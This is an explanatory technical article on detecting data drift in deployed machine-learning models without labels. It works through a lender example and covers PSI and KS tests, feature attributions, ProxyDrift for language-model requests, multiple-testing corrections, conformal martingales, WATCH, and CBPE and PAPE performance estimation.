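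Cerqueira and colleagues tested ten methods on 19 data streams. After each alarm, the system obtained labels for the latest 500 or 1,000 cases and trained a new model. The table shows average ranks for the methods that detected drift without labels and for two simple baselines. Lower ranks are better. Cohen's kappa measures how much more a model's predictions agree with the true labels than would be expected by chance.

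| Method | Rank by kappa | Rank by labels used |
|---|---|---|
| STUDD | 6.97 | 3.50 |
| KS test on model outputs, moving reference | 6.58 | 4.34 |
| KS test on model outputs, fixed reference | 5.79 | 4.76 |
| KS test on each feature | 4.50 | 8.58 |
| No retraining | 7.82 | 2.13 |
| Retraining after every batch | 4.16 | 9.24 |

STUDD used the fewest labels of the four detectors, but its models had the worst average performance rank. The feature test led to the best models, but on many streams it raised alarms so often that the system retrained almost constantly. Its results are therefore little evidence of whether it can detect when retraining is necessary.

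On one insect dataset with a sudden shift, STUDD reached a kappa of 0.79 with labels for 19% of the data, matching a detector that received every true label immediately. But it missed the changes in a stream of bicycle rentals, where its kappa was 0.02, no better than without retraining. The feature test reached a kappa of 0.33 on that stream, with labels for 98% of the data.

On the one credit-scoring dataset, all four label-free detectors had a kappa of 0.10, the same as a model that was never retrained. An error-based detector reached 0.24 with immediate labels, but only 0.14 when labels arrived 500 cases late.

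### Feature attributions

A model can produce the same scores as before for different reasons. *Feature attributions* divide a prediction among the features. *Shapley values*, a common version, add up to the difference between a case's prediction and the average prediction. If an applicant's predicted risk is 12% and the average is 7%, debt might contribute +6 percentage points and income −1. *Explanation Shift* (2023) proposes comparing the distributions of these contributions in the training data and in new data.

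In the paper's example, a model adds two independent features, x₁ and x₂. In the training data, x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges swap. The distribution of predictions stays exactly the same, from 1 to 3 with most of them near 2. (The paper mistakenly gives an even spread from 0 to 3.) But the contribution of x₁, measured from its training average, lies between −0.5 and 0.5 in the training data and between 0.5 and 1.5 in the new data.

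This works only if the average stays fixed at its training value. If the software recalculates it from the new data, the contributions again lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the shift disappears.

Because the contributions add up to the prediction minus a constant, any change in the distribution of predictions also changes the distribution of attributions. Attributions therefore contain all the information in the predictions and some information about the features behind them. They leave out most of what the model doesn't use. In a linear model, a feature with a weight of zero always contributes zero, so monitoring attributions won't detect a shift in that feature alone.

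*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) reports that comparing attributions was more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than comparing the data directly. But a model's behaviour can change without its accuracy falling. The thesis also discusses the method's complexity and the reliability of explanations as limitations. For example, different ways of calculating Shapley values can divide the credit between two strongly correlated features differently.

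### Closeness to the task and changes the model ignores

Output-based signals are closer to the model's task, but they miss input changes that do not affect the model's outputs, such as the switch from annual to monthly income at a lender whose model relies mostly on credit scores. The adversarial images are the opposite case, because they change the outputs a lot but barely change the distribution of each pixel.

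A change can be harmful even if the model doesn't respond to it. Suppose the lender starts recording job security only after the model is trained. The deployed model doesn't use the new field, so a collapse in job security could double the default rate without directly affecting the model's scores, margin density or attributions. Conversely, a shift toward applicants with better credit scores can change all three while the model remains accurate.

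The lender therefore has good reason to monitor at least two representations and to investigate alarms from each differently. If the features shift but the outputs stay stable, the lender should check the form, the data pipeline and any other calculations that use those features. If the outputs shift too, it also needs to check how many applicants it now approves and whether the model was trained on enough cases like the new ones.

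### Text inputs to language models

For text, operators can compare embeddings of the messages, the model's answers, or categories assigned to the messages. Saeed and colleagues tested the first two on language models that choose among fixed options. When all inputs after a certain point came from a new domain, such as banking questions or financial news, the distance to the reference embeddings revealed the shift in 97% to 98% of streams after about 12 inputs. When half of the requests fitted none of the specific options, the detection rate was 98%.

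The distance missed nearly every change to the list of options because the researchers computed the embedding from the input text alone. One such change, adding an option that nearly duplicated another, cut the smaller model's accuracy from 73% to 59%. A chi-squared test on the predicted answers detected 64% to 70% of the changes to the options.

As described earlier, this test also detected changes in how often each option was correct, which the confidence signals missed because the model was equally confident whichever option it chose. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, by contrast, the predicted class was one of the weakest representations. It discards almost everything about an image, but it keeps the information needed to detect a shift in which only the mix of classes changes.

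Categories are easier to interpret than embeddings, and an operator can store them without keeping the messages. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft uses in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules prevent the developers from reading users' requests, so a language model inside a protected system describes each request along 17 dimensions, including intent, subject, formality, urgency and emotion. Software adds four more that need no interpretation: the number of characters, the number of words, the language and the types of attached file. Only these 21 categorical descriptions leave the protected system.

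ProxyDrift mainly compares live requests with the test set that developers use to evaluate the product. For each dimension, it computes the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence after scaling it to run from 0 to 1. It then corrects this distance for chance:

alignment = 1 − (observed distance) / (average distance after shuffling the test set's shares among the categories)

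Negative values count as zero. Suppose 70% of live requests ask for a new document, 20% for an edit and 10% for a summary, and the test set's shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The distance is 0.10. The average distance over all six ways of assigning the test set's shares to the three categories is 0.38, so the alignment is 1 − 0.10/0.38, or about 0.74. The developers consider an alignment of at least two thirds good.

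ProxyDrift defines "chance" by shuffling the shares of the categories, whereas a permutation test would shuffle the individual requests. The alignment is therefore 0.74 whether the test set has 100 requests or 100,000. Like PSI, the score doesn't show whether random sampling could have produced the difference.

ProxyDrift combines the 21 scores into a weighted average. Experts set the weights, which the calculation reduces for dimensions that largely repeat others. For requests to create Excel files in one week of April 2026, the developers' old hand-made test set had an overall alignment of only 0.28. They then generated artificial requests to match the live traffic, which raised the alignment to 0.92. A simpler generator that ignored all relations between dimensions still reached 0.90, so the score barely responds to changes in how the categories combine.

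The mismatch may have made the product look better than it was. A language model that graded the product's accuracy from 1 to 5 gave it 4.29 on the old test set and 3.71 on the new one. But artificial requests may be harder for other reasons.

The categories can also be wrong. To check them, Levit and colleagues had a language model write requests from the category descriptions, then classified those requests. At first, the original and recovered descriptions differed by an average of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clearer definitions and better categories reduced this to 0.16, although rare emotions such as curiosity were still often labeled "neutral". An operator also has to keep the classifying model fixed or reclassify the reference data after an update. Otherwise, a new version can change the category shares even when users have not changed.

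To find out which dimensions matter to users, Levit and colleagues analysed 5,293 interactions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Seven dimensions consistently helped to predict the rating, though the improvements were small: sentiment, intent, emotion, subject, creativity of the requested output, formality and number of words. Frustrated requests received a thumbs-down 93% of the time, but it is hard to judge how unusual that is because the paper gives the overall share of thumbs-up ratings as 70.5% in one place and 27% in another.

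In a separate analysis of questions about Excel files, Levit and colleagues added categories for whether a question depended on formulas, filters or sorting, charts, or cell formatting. All four kinds of question had more negative ratings than average, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The analysis led the developers to discover that the software had been removing some of this information before passing the file to the model. Restoring it fixed 8 of the 20 failed answers they rechecked. Before the repair, a rise in questions about formulas would probably have lowered the ratings, so the share of such questions is useful to monitor.

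## False alarms when tests are repeated

Monitoring several features or representations takes many tests, which the operator repeats whenever new data arrive. Suppose a lender runs one test a day at the 5% level, each on a new batch of applications. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the lender tests 14 independent features each day, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% every day. Over 30 days it should expect 21 false alarms, spread over about 15 days. Singh warns of *alarm fatigue*, in which engineers start to ignore alarms or turn them off.

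*Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) adds that overlapping windows make the problem worse, but this is true only because overlap allows more tests. Suppose the lender tests a month's applications at ten evenly spaced points, each time using all the data so far. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, compared with 40% for ten tests on separate data, because tests that share data tend to be wrong together. But if the lender tests at 50 points, the chance is 32%, and it approaches 100% if the testing never stops. In simulations with 100 data points, *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020) also found that repeated tests on overlapping windows raised the false alarm rate far above the intended 5%.

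### Correcting for the number of tests

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 14 features, the lender raises an alarm only for a p-value below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. The chance of any false alarm that day is then at most 5%, even if the features are correlated.

The stricter level makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the self-employed share rises from 20% to 24% and each window holds 1,000 applications. A test at the 5% level detects this change 58% of the time. Correcting for 14 features lowers the detection rate to 23%, and correcting for 14 features on 30 days (420 tests) lowers it to 5%. The last correction also requires p-values below 0.00012, and a permutation test needs at least about 8,400 shuffles to produce one that small.

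A less strict option is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/14, and flags the first k features. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.009 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.1. The first four limits are 0.0036, 0.0071, 0.0107 and 0.0143, so the procedure flags four features, while Bonferroni flags one. If no feature has changed, the lender still gets a false alarm on up to 5% of days. For systems with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues recommend versions of false discovery rate control designed for tests that keep arriving.

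### Average run length

The *average run length* is the average time until the first false alarm when nothing changes. For independent tests at level α it is 1/α, or 20 days for one daily test at 5%. With 14 features tested daily at 5% without correction, it is about two days. To average one false alarm a year, the lender would have to test each of the 14 features at a level of about 0.0002.

A detector can have a long average run length and still be likely to raise a false alarm early. For example, a detector that has a 50% chance of a false alarm on day 1, and otherwise raises its first on day 1,999, has an average run length of 1,000 days. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) therefore also limit the chance of an early false alarm. If their detector has a guaranteed average run length of 10,000 cases, the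 chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 cases is at most 10%.

An operator has to choose between a guarantee on the average run length, which is the average time before a false alarm, and a guarantee on the chance of ever raising one. A detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm. If the chance of *ever* raising one is below 100%, some runs never end, so the average run length is infinite. This second, stronger guarantee suits an operator for whom any false alarm would be very disruptive, for example by taking a medical system out of service.

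Setting a threshold that gives a target run length is difficult when successive tests share data. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, found that the usual approximations could miss the target considerably. They instead simulate the detector without drift and vary the threshold over time so that a false alarm is equally likely at every step.

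### Seasons and correlated records

These calculations assume that, without drift, all cases come independently from one distribution. Seasonal data violate this assumption. If the lender compares December with July, a test may correctly detect a harmless seasonal change. A Bonferroni correction doesn't help, because with enough loan applications the p-value will fall below any threshold. Using the whole previous year as the reference doesn't help either, since a mixture of twelve months differs from each single month. Comparing December with earlier Decembers is better, but leaves few reference periods.

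Correlated records cause false alarms even when the population is stable. Suppose consecutive applications have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with every further step between them. The variance of a large window's average is then three times what it would be with independent records, and a test of the average at a nominal 5% level raises false alarms 26% of the time. Larger windows don't reduce this rate. In simulations with this kind of correlation, *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) found that its unadjusted detector always raised an alarm. Allowing for the correlation when estimating the variance helped, unless the correlation was strong or the change was small.

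A permutation test has the same weakness, because shuffling single applications breaks up groups of similar ones. If brokers send applications in groups, the lender can shuffle whole groups instead. The lender can also run the monitor on several stable past years and count the alarms, which tests the whole set-up under realistic conditions. But five years contain only 60 months, too few to set a threshold that allows one false alarm in 100 months.

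### Trivial changes in large samples

With very large samples, tests detect changes that nobody needs to act on. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose share of male clients rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 clients in each period, its KS test, which treats the first sample's 50% as exact, gives a p-value of 0.0015. Allowing for chance in both samples raises the p-value to about 0.025, which is still below 0.05. A cancer-registry study, *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, found significant differences between most of the years it compared, even after a Bonferroni correction, but the size of the differences was only 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

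du Pisanie and colleagues propose an *effect size*, which divides the change in a category's share by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the old share. For the male clients it is 0.01, well below their suggested threshold of 0.1 for the average over categories. This measure doesn't depend on sample size, but it also doesn't allow for chance. With 50 clients and no real change, it would exceed 0.1 about half the time.

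Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, instead test whether the change exceeds a tolerance. Their method allows each category's share to differ from its reference value by up to δ, and computes how large the chi-squared statistic could get by chance under the worst change within that limit. A small excess leads to closer monitoring, and a larger one leads to rebuilding the model.

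Potgieter and colleagues recommend setting δ to a multiple of the standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows. In their example with 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories, δ corresponds to about 15 borrowers in a category of 500, or 3%. With a million borrowers, the same rule would allow about 150 in a category of 50,000, or 0.3%. The rule therefore brings back part of the problem it is meant to solve. A fixed tolerance, such as half a percentage point, avoids this.

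### PSI in small samples

PSI has the opposite problem: with a fixed threshold, small samples set off alarms by chance. Every bin's share varies a little from sample to sample, and PSI counts each difference as positive, so the differences can't cancel out. Suppose there are B bins, n current cases and m reference cases. If nothing has changed, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is B − 1, so

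expected PSI ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins, 50 current cases and a very large reference, the expected PSI is 9/50, or 0.18, just below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. By this approximation, PSI exceeds 0.2 in about 35% of such samples. Potgieter and colleagues ran a million simulations for each sample size. PSI reached the higher threshold of 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50, 0.9% of samples of 100 and almost none of 200.

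The same real change can also lead to different decisions depending on sample size. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated a moderate shift with a true PSI of 0.1, the measured PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples with 50 observations but only 0.03% of samples with 500.

*Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) derives a threshold from the chi-squared distribution instead. For ten bins at the 5% level, the threshold is 16.9 × (1/n + 1/m), which gives 0.34 for 50 current cases and a very large reference, and 0.034 for two samples of 1,000. Simulation is more accurate when bins contain few cases. du Pisanie and colleagues draw many samples of the current size from the reference shares, compute PSI for each, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed.

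### Singh's false-alarm study

In a July 2026 study, Singh measured how often false alarms occur in a simulated monitoring system by drawing 30 daily batches from the Adult census data without adding drift, and repeated this five times. The table compares the average number of days with a PSI alarm with the number the chi-squared approximation predicts, assuming 14 independent features with ten equal bins each.

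| Cases per day | Expected PSI per feature | Predicted alarm days | Alarm days in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | Under 0.1 | 1.6 |

The bias explains the result at 50 cases but not the others. The approximation underestimates the chance of an alarm in small samples, but even three times the predicted chance per feature would give less than one alarm day at 150 cases. Empty bins are a plausible cause of the other results, because the census data contain many rare categories, such as uncommon countries of birth. If five categories that each made up 1% of the reference data are absent from a batch, and the software replaces each zero with 0.0001, they add about 0.23 to PSI. Singh's advice to use PSI only above about 200 cases may therefore not apply to other data or software.

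The results for the Bonferroni correction are harder to trust. Singh reports in the summary that the correction substantially reduced false alarms for KS, MMD and LSDD (the density-difference method) and somewhat reduced sensitivity. But in the detailed results, false alarms are the same with and without the correction at all ten batch sizes. The sensitivity results include no corrected tests, so they don't show a loss. Singh also gives the corrected significance level, 0.05/14, as 0.007 instead of 0.0036. MMD and LSDD each run a single test on all features together, so they don't need a correction for 14 features.

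The uncorrected results also contain too few false alarms. MMD raised 9 in 1,500 simulated days (0.6%), but a permutation test at the 5% level should have raised about 75. The observed rate is close to the stricter 0.7% level, so Singh may have used that level for both sets of results. The study's low false-alarm rates for these detectors are therefore not good evidence of how they perform at the 5% level.

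Singh also used only one dataset and changed only one feature. The drift-free batches were random draws from a fixed table, so they had no seasonal patterns or clusters of similar records. A real system would probably raise more false alarms.

### Betting against "no change"

Some methods let an operator check for drift after every case without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. They treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with capital of 1 and can never go into debt. If nothing has changed, each bet is fair, so the expected capital after a bet equals the capital before it. A capital process with these properties is called a *test martingale*.

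*Ville's inequality* then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches c to at most 1/c. If the capital reached 100 more than 1% of the time, a bettor who stopped there would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. An operator who raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

A *conformal test martingale* makes such bets without knowing the distribution of the data. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) give each case a score, such as its distance from the nearest training case. The p-value of a new case is the share of all cases so far, including the new one, that score lower, with ties broken at random. If the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning every order is equally likely, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. When unfamiliar applications start to arrive, high p-values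 become more common.

Their betting method, the Simple Jumper, divides the capital into three pots. One bets on low p-values, one doesn't bet, and one bets on high p-values. Suppose the pots hold 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, and the new application is further from the training data than 95% of the cases so far, so p = 0.95. The update has three steps:

1. Take 1% of the money in each pot and share the total equally among the three. This lets the method change its bets later.
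2. Multiply each pot by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1.
3. Add up the pots to get the new capital.

| Pot | Before | After sharing | Multiplier | After the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low p-values (ε = −1) | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.55 | 0.111 |
| No bet (ε = 0) | 0.300 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.300 |
| High p-values (ε = 1) | 0.500 | 0.498 | 1.45 | 0.723 |
| Total | 1.000 | 1.000 | | 1.134 |

One unusual application raises the capital by only 13%. In a long run of them, each would eventually multiply the capital by nearly 1.5, so a new monitor that starts with equal pots would reach 100 after about 15 in a row.

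Vovk and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. The median delay in detecting the change was 29 red wines with the distance score, which doesn't use labels, and 55 with the best score based on the model's errors in predicting wine quality. But red and white wines differ greatly in their measured chemistry, so this is an easy test for an input monitor. A score based on errors also has the advantage of ignoring covariate shift that the model can handle.

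### Why a late change takes longer to detect

While nothing changes, the capital usually shrinks, but large gains in a few runs keep its average at 1. If it has fallen to 0.001 when drift begins, it must grow 100,000-fold to reach 100. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use two older procedures that measure growth since an earlier time. *CUSUM* divides the current capital by its lowest earlier value, and *Shiryaev-Roberts* divides it by each earlier value and adds the results. With an alarm threshold of c and no drift, both run for an average of at least c cases before a false alarm, but neither limits the chance of ever raising one.

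Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that standard conformal martingales can take time proportional to the length of the stable period to detect a change. They instead start a new bettor at every case and give each a share of the original stake. The shares add up to no more than 1, so the 1/c limit still holds. Because recent bettors haven't lost money during the stable period, the delay grows only with the logarithm of that period's length. In a simulation where the average rose by 1.2 standard deviations, this method detected the change about 350 times faster than the standard one when the change came at the latest point they tried. The theory assumes independent cases.

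### WATCH and mild covariate shift

A conformal martingale that uses only inputs will raise an alarm for any lasting change it can detect, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid alarms for covariate shift that a statistical correction can handle. It runs two martingales in parallel. The first scores only the inputs, by their distance to the nearest neighbour. The second scores the model's errors, such as the difference between the prediction and the true answer.

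When the input martingale crosses a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. It then weights the earlier cases by these estimates when computing the p-values of new errors.

Suppose there are 100 earlier loans, 80 to salaried and 20 to self-employed borrowers, and the model makes larger errors for the self-employed. In WATCH, the p-value is the share of cases with a *larger* error. If 2 salaried and 8 self-employed cases have larger errors than a new loan, its p-value is about 0.10. If the self-employed share has risen to 40%, each salaried case gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each self-employed case 0.4/0.2 = 2. The p-value becomes (2 × 0.75 + 8 × 2)/100, or about 0.18. The error is now less unusual because borrowers with larger errors have become more common. If only the mix has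 changed, the weighted p-values stay evenly spread and the capital doesn't grow.

The input martingale, the classifier and the weights need no new labels, but the error martingale needs the true label for each new case. The lender would therefore have to wait a year for the part of WATCH that distinguishes mild shift from harmful shift. Until then, it could use WATCH only as an ordinary input monitor.

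Prinster and colleagues also use the two martingales to diagnose the cause of an alarm. They infer concept drift if only the error martingale raises one, and a covariate shift too extreme to correct if both do. The second inference is less certain, because P(X) and P(Y|X) may both have changed.

On American medical-spending data with a benign covariate shift, the standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms while WATCH, on average, did not. On three datasets with concept drift, WATCH needed 116 to 190 labelled cases on average to detect the change, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks how often the model's prediction ranges miss the true answer. The standard martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so WATCH's weighting barely slowed detection. These figures don't include the time it takes for labels to arrive.

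WATCH's false-alarm guarantee requires accurate weights. In one simulation, a logistic regression estimated them so badly that WATCH raised an alarm for a shift that a neural network could handle. Once WATCH starts adapting, it compares every new case with the same earlier cases, so the p-values are no longer fully independent. The guarantee then holds exactly only if those earlier cases perfectly represent the old distribution of scores.

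A later revision of the paper corrected its main theorem by adding the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. Independent cases meet it, but applications that resemble the ones just before them do not. Dolin and colleagues likewise consider exchangeability a fragile assumption in hospitals, where records are correlated over time, within sites and through treatment.

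## Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

While the lender waits for the labels that WATCH needs, it helps to keep apart three properties that a change can have:

- A change is *detectable* if it alters the distribution of whatever the operator monitors enough for a test to pick it up.
- It is *relevant to the model* if it alters the model's outputs.
- It is *harmful* if it worsens a stated measure of performance by more than a stated margin.

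A change can have one of these properties without the others. A shift in a field that the model never uses is detectable but not relevant. The new camera angles in COIL-100 were detectable but did no harm. The cut in working hours harms the lender, although it alters neither the inputs nor the outputs. Whether a change is harmful also depends on the metric, since a change can worsen a model's calibration without altering its AUROC.

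### Changing a network's representation but not its outputs

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built an experiment on this distinction. They applied two published neural networks, each trained on a different collection of chest X-rays, to 2,000 images from a third collection. They studied five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Each network turns an image into 1,024 numbers and computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every output as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. It then converts each logit into a probability.

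One monitor compressed the 1,024 numbers to 64 principal components, and another used the five logits. Both compared 200 reference images with 200 current ones, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and a permutation test at the 5% level.

A weighted sum can stay the same while the numbers in it change. If an output is 2h₁ + h₂, for example, raising h₁ by 1 and lowering h₂ by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Badea and colleagues calculated changes of this kind that preserve all 18 of a network's outputs, and applied them at three sizes in both networks. The PCA monitor raised an alarm all six times and the logit monitor never did. No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

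The logit monitor was certain not to raise an alarm, because the logits were the same before and after. But the PCA monitor did respond to the harmless changes, and their size was plausible, since their MMD values fell within the range that altered images produced. The PCA monitor could also miss a change. It never raised an alarm when the researchers made a change only in directions that PCA had discarded.

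They then altered the images themselves in ten ways, such as blur, noise, rotation and brightness, each at three strengths. Across these 30 conditions and both networks, the PCA monitor detected 97% of the changes and the logit monitor detected 52%. On unaltered images, both monitors raised alarms 3% to 7% of the time.

Badea and colleagues tested which signals predict harm by fitting a simple regression to nine kinds of alteration in one network and using it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other. Their baseline always predicted the average harm of the nine kinds. The table shows each signal's error divided by the baseline's, so values below 1 are better than the baseline.

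| Signal | Harm to Brier score | Harm to AUROC | Harm to F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Shift in average logits | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on the 64 components | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The average probabilities predicted damage to the Brier score best and damage to the other two measures worst. This makes some sense because the Brier score uses the probabilities themselves, while the AUROC depends only on how they rank the images. The researchers had planned only the Brier comparison in advance, and they ran no significance tests on the other two.

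Badea and colleagues had required an average AUROC of at least 0.75 on the new images, but their two networks reached only 0.733 and 0.714. The researchers kept the networks anyway, disclosed the decision and narrowed their claims. A weak model may lose accuracy differently from a good one, so the figures on harm are uncertain. The result for the six interventions that preserved every output doesn't depend on how good the network is.

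They later repeated the experiment with two other networks, which passed a lower gate of 0.70 with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.772. The representation monitor again detected all six output-preserving changes, and the logit monitor again detected none. On the altered images, the two monitors raised alarms in 57 and 36 of 60 cases, respectively. This time, however, the representation signals predicted harm to the Brier score better than the baseline, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.59, against 0.40 for the average probabilities. The claim that a representation alarm carries no information about this kind of harm therefore rests on the two weaker networks. Stronger alterations also tend to do more damage, so a signal can predict harm in such a test just by tracking their strength, and real drift may not follow that pattern.

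### Estimating accuracy by reweighting

A monitor's alarm doesn't measure how much the model's performance has changed, so the operator still has to guess. Another approach is to estimate a performance measure, such as accuracy, directly.

Take the earlier model that serves groups A and B equally often, with accuracies of 95% and 85% on labelled reference data. The traffic then moves to 20% A and 80% B. If accuracy within each group has not changed, overall accuracy is now

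0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 85% = 87%

The operator learns that accuracy has dropped from 90% to 87% without any new labels. But if concept drift has also cut accuracy in group B to 70%, true accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, while the estimate is still 87%. No estimator that uses only inputs and a fixed model's outputs can avoid this error, because concept drift can occur without changing either.

With many features, the operator can't list every group. *Importance weighting*, which WATCH also uses, weights each labelled reference case by how common cases like it are now relative to the reference window. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, get the weights from a classifier that separates reference cases from current ones. With windows of equal size, the weight is h/(1 − h), where h is the classifier's probability that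 the case is current. In the example, h is 80/130 for group B and 20/70 for group A, so the weights are 1.6 and 0.4. The weighted accuracy of the reference cases is again 87%.

Like other density ratios, these weights are unreliable for cases that are rare in the reference data. If group B made up only 1% of 1,000 reference cases, ten labels would determine 80% of the estimate.

The operator also has to know which kind of shift has occurred. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, in general, a method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and vice versa. For example, suppose the lender's model predicts that everyone will repay, and the self-employed share rises from 20% to about 22%. If this is covariate shift, the default rate is now 7.2% and the model's accuracy is 92.8%. If it is label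 shift, the default rate is 14%, as calculated earlier, and the accuracy is 86%.

### Calibrated confidence: CBPE and PAPE

*Confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE) uses the model's own probabilities in place of the missing labels. If the model is well calibrated, these probabilities show how many defaults to expect. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, set out the method:

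1. On labelled reference data, make sure that the model's scores are calibrated, and correct them if necessary.
2. Among current cases that the model predicts to be positive, add up the scores. The sum is the expected number of true positives, and the remaining cases are the expected false positives.
3. Among cases that it predicts to be negative, the sum of the scores is the expected number of false negatives, and the rest are the expected true negatives.
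4. Compute accuracy, precision, recall or any other measure from these four counts.

Suppose the lender flags applicants with a risk above 50%. In one month, it flags 100 applicants with a risk of 60% each and passes 900 with a risk of 5% each. In a later month, it flags 200 and passes 800, and the risk per applicant in each group is the same as before.

| | Earlier month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
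| Expected true positives | 60 | 120 |
| Expected false positives | 40 | 80 |
| Expected false negatives | 45 | 40 |
| Expected true negatives | 855 | 760 |
| Estimated accuracy | 91.5% | 88% |
| Estimated precision | 60% | 60% |
| Estimated recall | 57% | 75% |

Accuracy falls while recall rises, so whether this drift is harmful depends on which metric the lender cares about. Estimating only accuracy would not reveal the rise in recall.

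CBPE also gives a range for each estimate. It assumes that each prediction is independently right or wrong, with its own probability. For the later month, the 95% confidence range for accuracy is about 86% to 90%. In simulations with perfectly calibrated scores, Kivimäki and colleagues found that such ranges contained the true value slightly more often than intended. The range accounts for random variation in the outcomes but not for calibration errors.

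Those errors can be much larger. Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on eight public tabular datasets, using 1,000 random windows of 500 cases from each. On new data from the original population, the average error in estimated accuracy was below half a percentage point for every dataset. On data from a shifted population, it was below four points for six datasets and 6.2 points for one on hypertension. (The paper calls these figures mean absolute errors, but they are too small for windows of 500 cases, so overestimates and underestimates must have cancelled out.)

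The eighth dataset, ASSISTments, comes from an online tutoring platform. The model's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6%, but CBPE's estimate was still about 90%, an error of 31.6 points. The error varied by only about 0.9 points either way between windows, so the estimates would have looked precise. After the shift, the model's probabilities were wrong by about 32 points on average. Across the datasets, the correlation between the calibration error and the error in estimated accuracy was 0.96, although ASSISTments probably accounts for much of it. An operator without labels can't measure the calibration error on current data, so they can't know whether the estimate is accurate.

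Covariate shift alone can make a model miscalibrated. Suppose half the applicants with a predicted default risk of 10% are salaried and half are self-employed, and that 6% of the salaried applicants and 14% of the self-employed ones default. The prediction is correct on average. If the self-employed later make up 80% of the applicants with this score, and the default rate within each group stays the same, 12.4% will default, but CBPE will still use 10% in its estimate.

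Białek and colleagues designed *probabilistic adaptive performance estimation* (PAPE) to correct this. PAPE computes importance weights as above, uses them to recalibrate the scores on the reference data, and then applies CBPE. In the example, it would raise the calibrated score from 10% to 12.4%. PAPE uses the recalibrated scores only to estimate performance, so the deployed model's decisions don't change.

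They compared the methods on American census data from 2015 to 2018. They trained models on the first year, used the second as the labelled reference, and estimated performance in later windows of 2,000 cases. After they removed unsuitable cases, 959 combinations of dataset and model remained. The table gives the average error in *standard errors*. A standard error is how much the measure typically varies by chance in a window of that size. For a model with 85% accuracy, it is 0.8 percentage points.

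| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing has changed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Even if performance were stable, an operator who assumed no change would have an error of about 0.8 by chance alone. PAPE comes close to that, but its lead over plain importance weighting is small. Assuming no change was also accurate enough whenever performance had moved by less than two standard errors, so the estimators were useful only for larger changes. Three of the four authors work at NannyML, which makes monitoring software. They state that PAPE doesn't work under concept drift and needs plenty of labelled reference data when there are many features.

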